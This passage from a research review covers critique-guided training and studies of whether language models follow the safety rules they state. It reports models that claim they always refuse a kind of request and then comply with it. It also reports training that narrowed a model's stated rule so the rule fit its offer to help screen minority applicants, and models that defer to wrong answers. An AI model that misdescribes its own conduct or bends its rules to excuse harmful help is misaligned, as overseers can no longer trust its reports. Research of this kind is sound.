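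To test how much critique quality mattered, the researchers gave the Phi-4 model 16 attempts at each question and chose one critique to use with all of them. A "helpful" critique had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "harmful" critique had done the opposite. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct final answer.

| Critique used for the revisions | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
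|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A separate critique of each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| One helpful critique | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| One random critique | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| One harmful critique | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On the science questions, a harmful critique eliminated the benefit of revising. On IFEval, the model still scored ten points higher after revising with a harmful critique than without revising, so much of the gain there probably came from the second attempt. The experiment did not test revision without a critique, which would have settled this. Some questions had no helpful or no harmful critique to choose, so the rows may differ less than the labels "helpful" and "harmful" imply.

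For training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it passed two filters. The outcome filter checks whether the strong model's revised answer is correct. The quality filter checks whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. If each filter returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a critique $f$ of answer $y$ to question $x$, with revised answer $\hat{y}$, stays in the training set when

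$$r_{\text{outcome}}(x, \hat{y}) \times r_{\text{quality}}(x, y, f) = 1.$$

The filters catch different problems. If the critic writes only "be clearer" and the model happens to fix an arithmetic slip while revising, the outcome filter would accept the critique, but the quality filter should reject it. A plausible comment that leads the model to abandon a correct answer might pass the quality filter but would fail the outcome filter. The strong model then learns by self-distillation from the critiques that pass both filters.

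Average accuracy on IFEval peaked at 68.7% during training, up from 61.6%. On held-out science questions, where a 4-billion-parameter model learned from a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, it peaked at 42.7%, up from 38.2%. The IFEval gain lasted until the end of training, but the science score fell back to 39.3%, and the science test had only 121 questions.

These results don't show that the filters made the training work, because Jin and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered critiques. The nearest evidence is the comparison of helpful and harmful critiques, which concerns revision without changes to the weights. The outcome filter also weakens the case for relying on weak supervisors, since someone or something has to know which revised answers are correct. A trainer with that knowledge could use it as a score, but Jin and colleagues did not compare their method with training on scores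 alone. Questions of conduct often have no answer key to filter by. A model that revises its VeryEasyHack answer after a bad critique may produce an answer that only looks responsible. Jin and colleagues call the IFEval experiment a test of alignment, but it measures skill at following instructions.

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate some bad criticism. CriticOPD's student improved even though some of the errors its critic listed in a separate test weren't real errors. The critic had the correct answer during training but not in that test, so its training critiques were probably more accurate. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports that training a model on its own critiques gave most of the improvement over GRPO that training it on oracle critiques gave. Each critique in the paper has two parts, a quotation that points to the mistaken step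 and a reason why the step is wrong. A critique with a poor reason could therefore still be useful if it points to the right step.

### When models accept bad advice

Filtering out mistaken criticism matters more because models often go along with wrong information. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, showed four models multiple-choice questions together with a claim about what someone else had answered. On questions they had answered correctly without such a claim, the models switched to the wrong option they were shown 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert, and 12.5% when the prompt attributed the same option to a majority. These claims came without arguments, and a detailed but mistaken critique might be more persuasive or easier to see through.

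Models also pick up errors from text that isn't presented as advice. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, a teacher model reached the student's particular wrong answer in 1% of attempts when it started the problem from scratch, but in 35% when it took over near the end of the student's flawed solution.

The damage from a fallible critic depends on how good the original answers were. If a fraction $a$ of them are right, and criticism fixes a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones but spoils a fraction $m$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

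$$(1-a)\,c - a\,m,$$

which is positive only when $a < c/(c+m)$. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. One self-correction method fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, so it would stop helping once the model was right about 84% of the time. Another fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, which puts the limit at about 91%. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same as the model improves, which they may not. But it shows why a critic that helps a weak model can harm a strong one without itself getting any worse, and why trainers who use critiques only on failed attempts avoid much of the risk.

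Some models have the opposite problem and fail to make full use of good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models repeated feedback on problems they had got wrong. After ten rounds, most of the remaining failures were cases where the feedback was good but the model hadn't fully used it. Whether a model accepts criticism is therefore a poor guide to whether the criticism is right.

### Stating a rule and following it

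Models often state safety rules that they don't follow. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models how they handled 45 categories of harmful request, then tested their behaviour in new conversations. Behaviour matched the stated rule 24.5% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B, 29.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 54.5% for GPT-4.1 and 80.0% for o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering. In most mismatches, the model complied after stating that it always refused such requests. The o4-mini figure excludes the 29% of categories for which the model gave no testable rule.

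Some of this probably happens because the model fails to recognise a harmful request, not because it disregards the rule. Most of the harmful prompts were altered versions of 450 originals, and the alterations reduced DeepSeek's refusal rate from 66% to 14%. But DeepSeek complied with about a third of even the originals, although it said it would always refuse in three quarters of the categories.

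In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make its stated rules and its answers agree. The model wrote a rule for a category of request and, separately, an answer to a particular request in that category. Eight copies of the original Llama, each told to judge from a different ethical outlook, then scored whether the answer complied with the rule. Reinforcement learning on these scores could change the rule to fit the answers (explanation training), change the answers to fit the rule (behaviour training), or do both.

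The researchers measured the result in two ways. In one test, Gemini read the model's rule and wrote a request that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. Refusal accuracy is the share of the first kind that the model did refuse. In the other test, Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The gain from seeing it is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}.$$

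If Gemini were right 60% of the time without the rule and 90% with it, the gain would be 0.75. A negative gain means that the rule made Gemini less accurate.

| Training | Refusal accuracy | Gain from seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Explanation | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Behaviour | 0.62 | −0.29 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Explanation training made the rules describe the model's behaviour far more accurately, but most of that gain did not come from better behaviour. In one example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out which minority candidates might struggle with a university's traditional values. The untrained model had a rule against discriminatory content but offered to help anyway. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like instructions for suicide and recipes for explosives,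 and the judges' agreement score rose from 0 to 1.

This also makes the rise from 0.36 to 0.92 harder to interpret, because Gemini wrote the test requests from each model's own rule. A rule that forbids only extreme things produces extreme test requests, which almost any chat model refuses. The 400 borderline requests are a better test because they were the same for every rule. A narrow rule can also score well on those, by correctly implying that the model will help with nearly everything.

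Behaviour training had the larger effect on conduct. Successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 1% to 10%. Training both sides cut successful attacks to 3.5%, and the model refused 7% of ordinary requests. The model learned this from scores alone, although the judges had a written rule when scoring.

The rule itself may have contributed little. Pres and colleagues also trained a version whose judge saw no rule and was asked only whether the model would endorse the answer. That version's refusal accuracy was slightly higher than after behaviour training. In the admissions example, the model trained on both sides declined to assess the candidates, but its stated rule covered graphic violence, not discrimination, so that rule was not why it refused. All eight judges still accepted the refusal as consistent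 with the rule.

### Explanations that track changing behaviour

An accurate self-description could still become outdated as training continues. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if one feature of the prompt were removed. The feature was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, an instruction that framed a moral dilemma as the user's own, or a stated role, such as fiction writer, in a request the model might refuse. The training labels described the original model's behaviour. A second loss term kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still drifted somewhat.

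Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks, so it had learned to describe itself more accurately than the labels did. Without the term that limited drift, the explanations matched the old model better than the new one. In a further experiment on the multiple-choice task, the explanations matched the new model better only when at least about 70% of the labels agreed with what the model currently did.

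When Guo and colleagues mixed in warm, sympathetic dialogues, which tend to make models agree with users more, or examples of direct refusals, the model's explanations also changed along with its behaviour. This could help developers notice side effects of training without collecting new labels. However, the researchers trained and tested each model on a single narrow task, and they found some evidence against their account of when the effect appears.

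They also looked for a link inside the model by copying internal activations from one prompt into another. This changed the model's answer and its explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the limit on drift. The same internal states evidently feed both, which is good evidence that the explanation isn't just a memorised phrase. But it doesn't mean that the explanation controls the answer, because the two could change together simply by depending on the same states.

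A model's account of its conduct can predict that conduct without controlling it. For example, a model might accurately report that it helps people break into networks unless they mention the police. It would score very well on these measures of agreement, though its conduct would be terrible. To find out whether a stated reason governs conduct, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the conduct changes too. It did in the cheese experiment, but the model in Baines and colleagues' shipping business abandoned its charter while still endorsing it. Claude's reports of its own beliefs have a milder version of the same gap.

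### Bare rejection has no reasons to get wrong

A critique can mislead a model by giving a false reason for rejecting an answer, whereas a bare rejection, even a mistaken one, gives no reason. If a critic wrongly blames the casual tone of the VeryEasyHack answer, a model that learns from the critique may recommend the same app more formally. A score of zero allows the same interpretation but doesn't encourage it.

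A reliable verdict can be more useful than unreliable reasoning. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models reconsidered their answers to multiple-choice questions. Telling them only whether their first answer was right improved accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over letting them reflect unaided. Part of that gain presumably came from models keeping correct answers that self-reflection might have led them to change. The verdict didn't tell the models how to correct a wrong answer, but with four options, a model could fix a third of its errors by guessing among the other three. In *Feedback Friction*, models did better with a strong model's explanations than with a verdict alone, which suggests that explanations add something when the critic is good. Both results concern performance at the time of use, not the effects of training.

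A lesson can also spread too far when the training gives no reasons. In Stephan and colleagues' comparison, the DPO model learned from pairs of answers with no stated scope, and its behaviour changed where it shouldn't have at least as much as that of the model with the feedback in its prompt. Those pairs were corrections, and no one has measured the same spread after bare rejection. C3PO could limit the spread because the feedback mentioned Python, so GPT-4 could write questions about C++ as examples where behaviour should stay the same. A trainer with only a score of zero for the VeryEasyHack answer couldn't tell whether the equivalent examples should be about people locked out of their own routers, real network software or harmless jokes.
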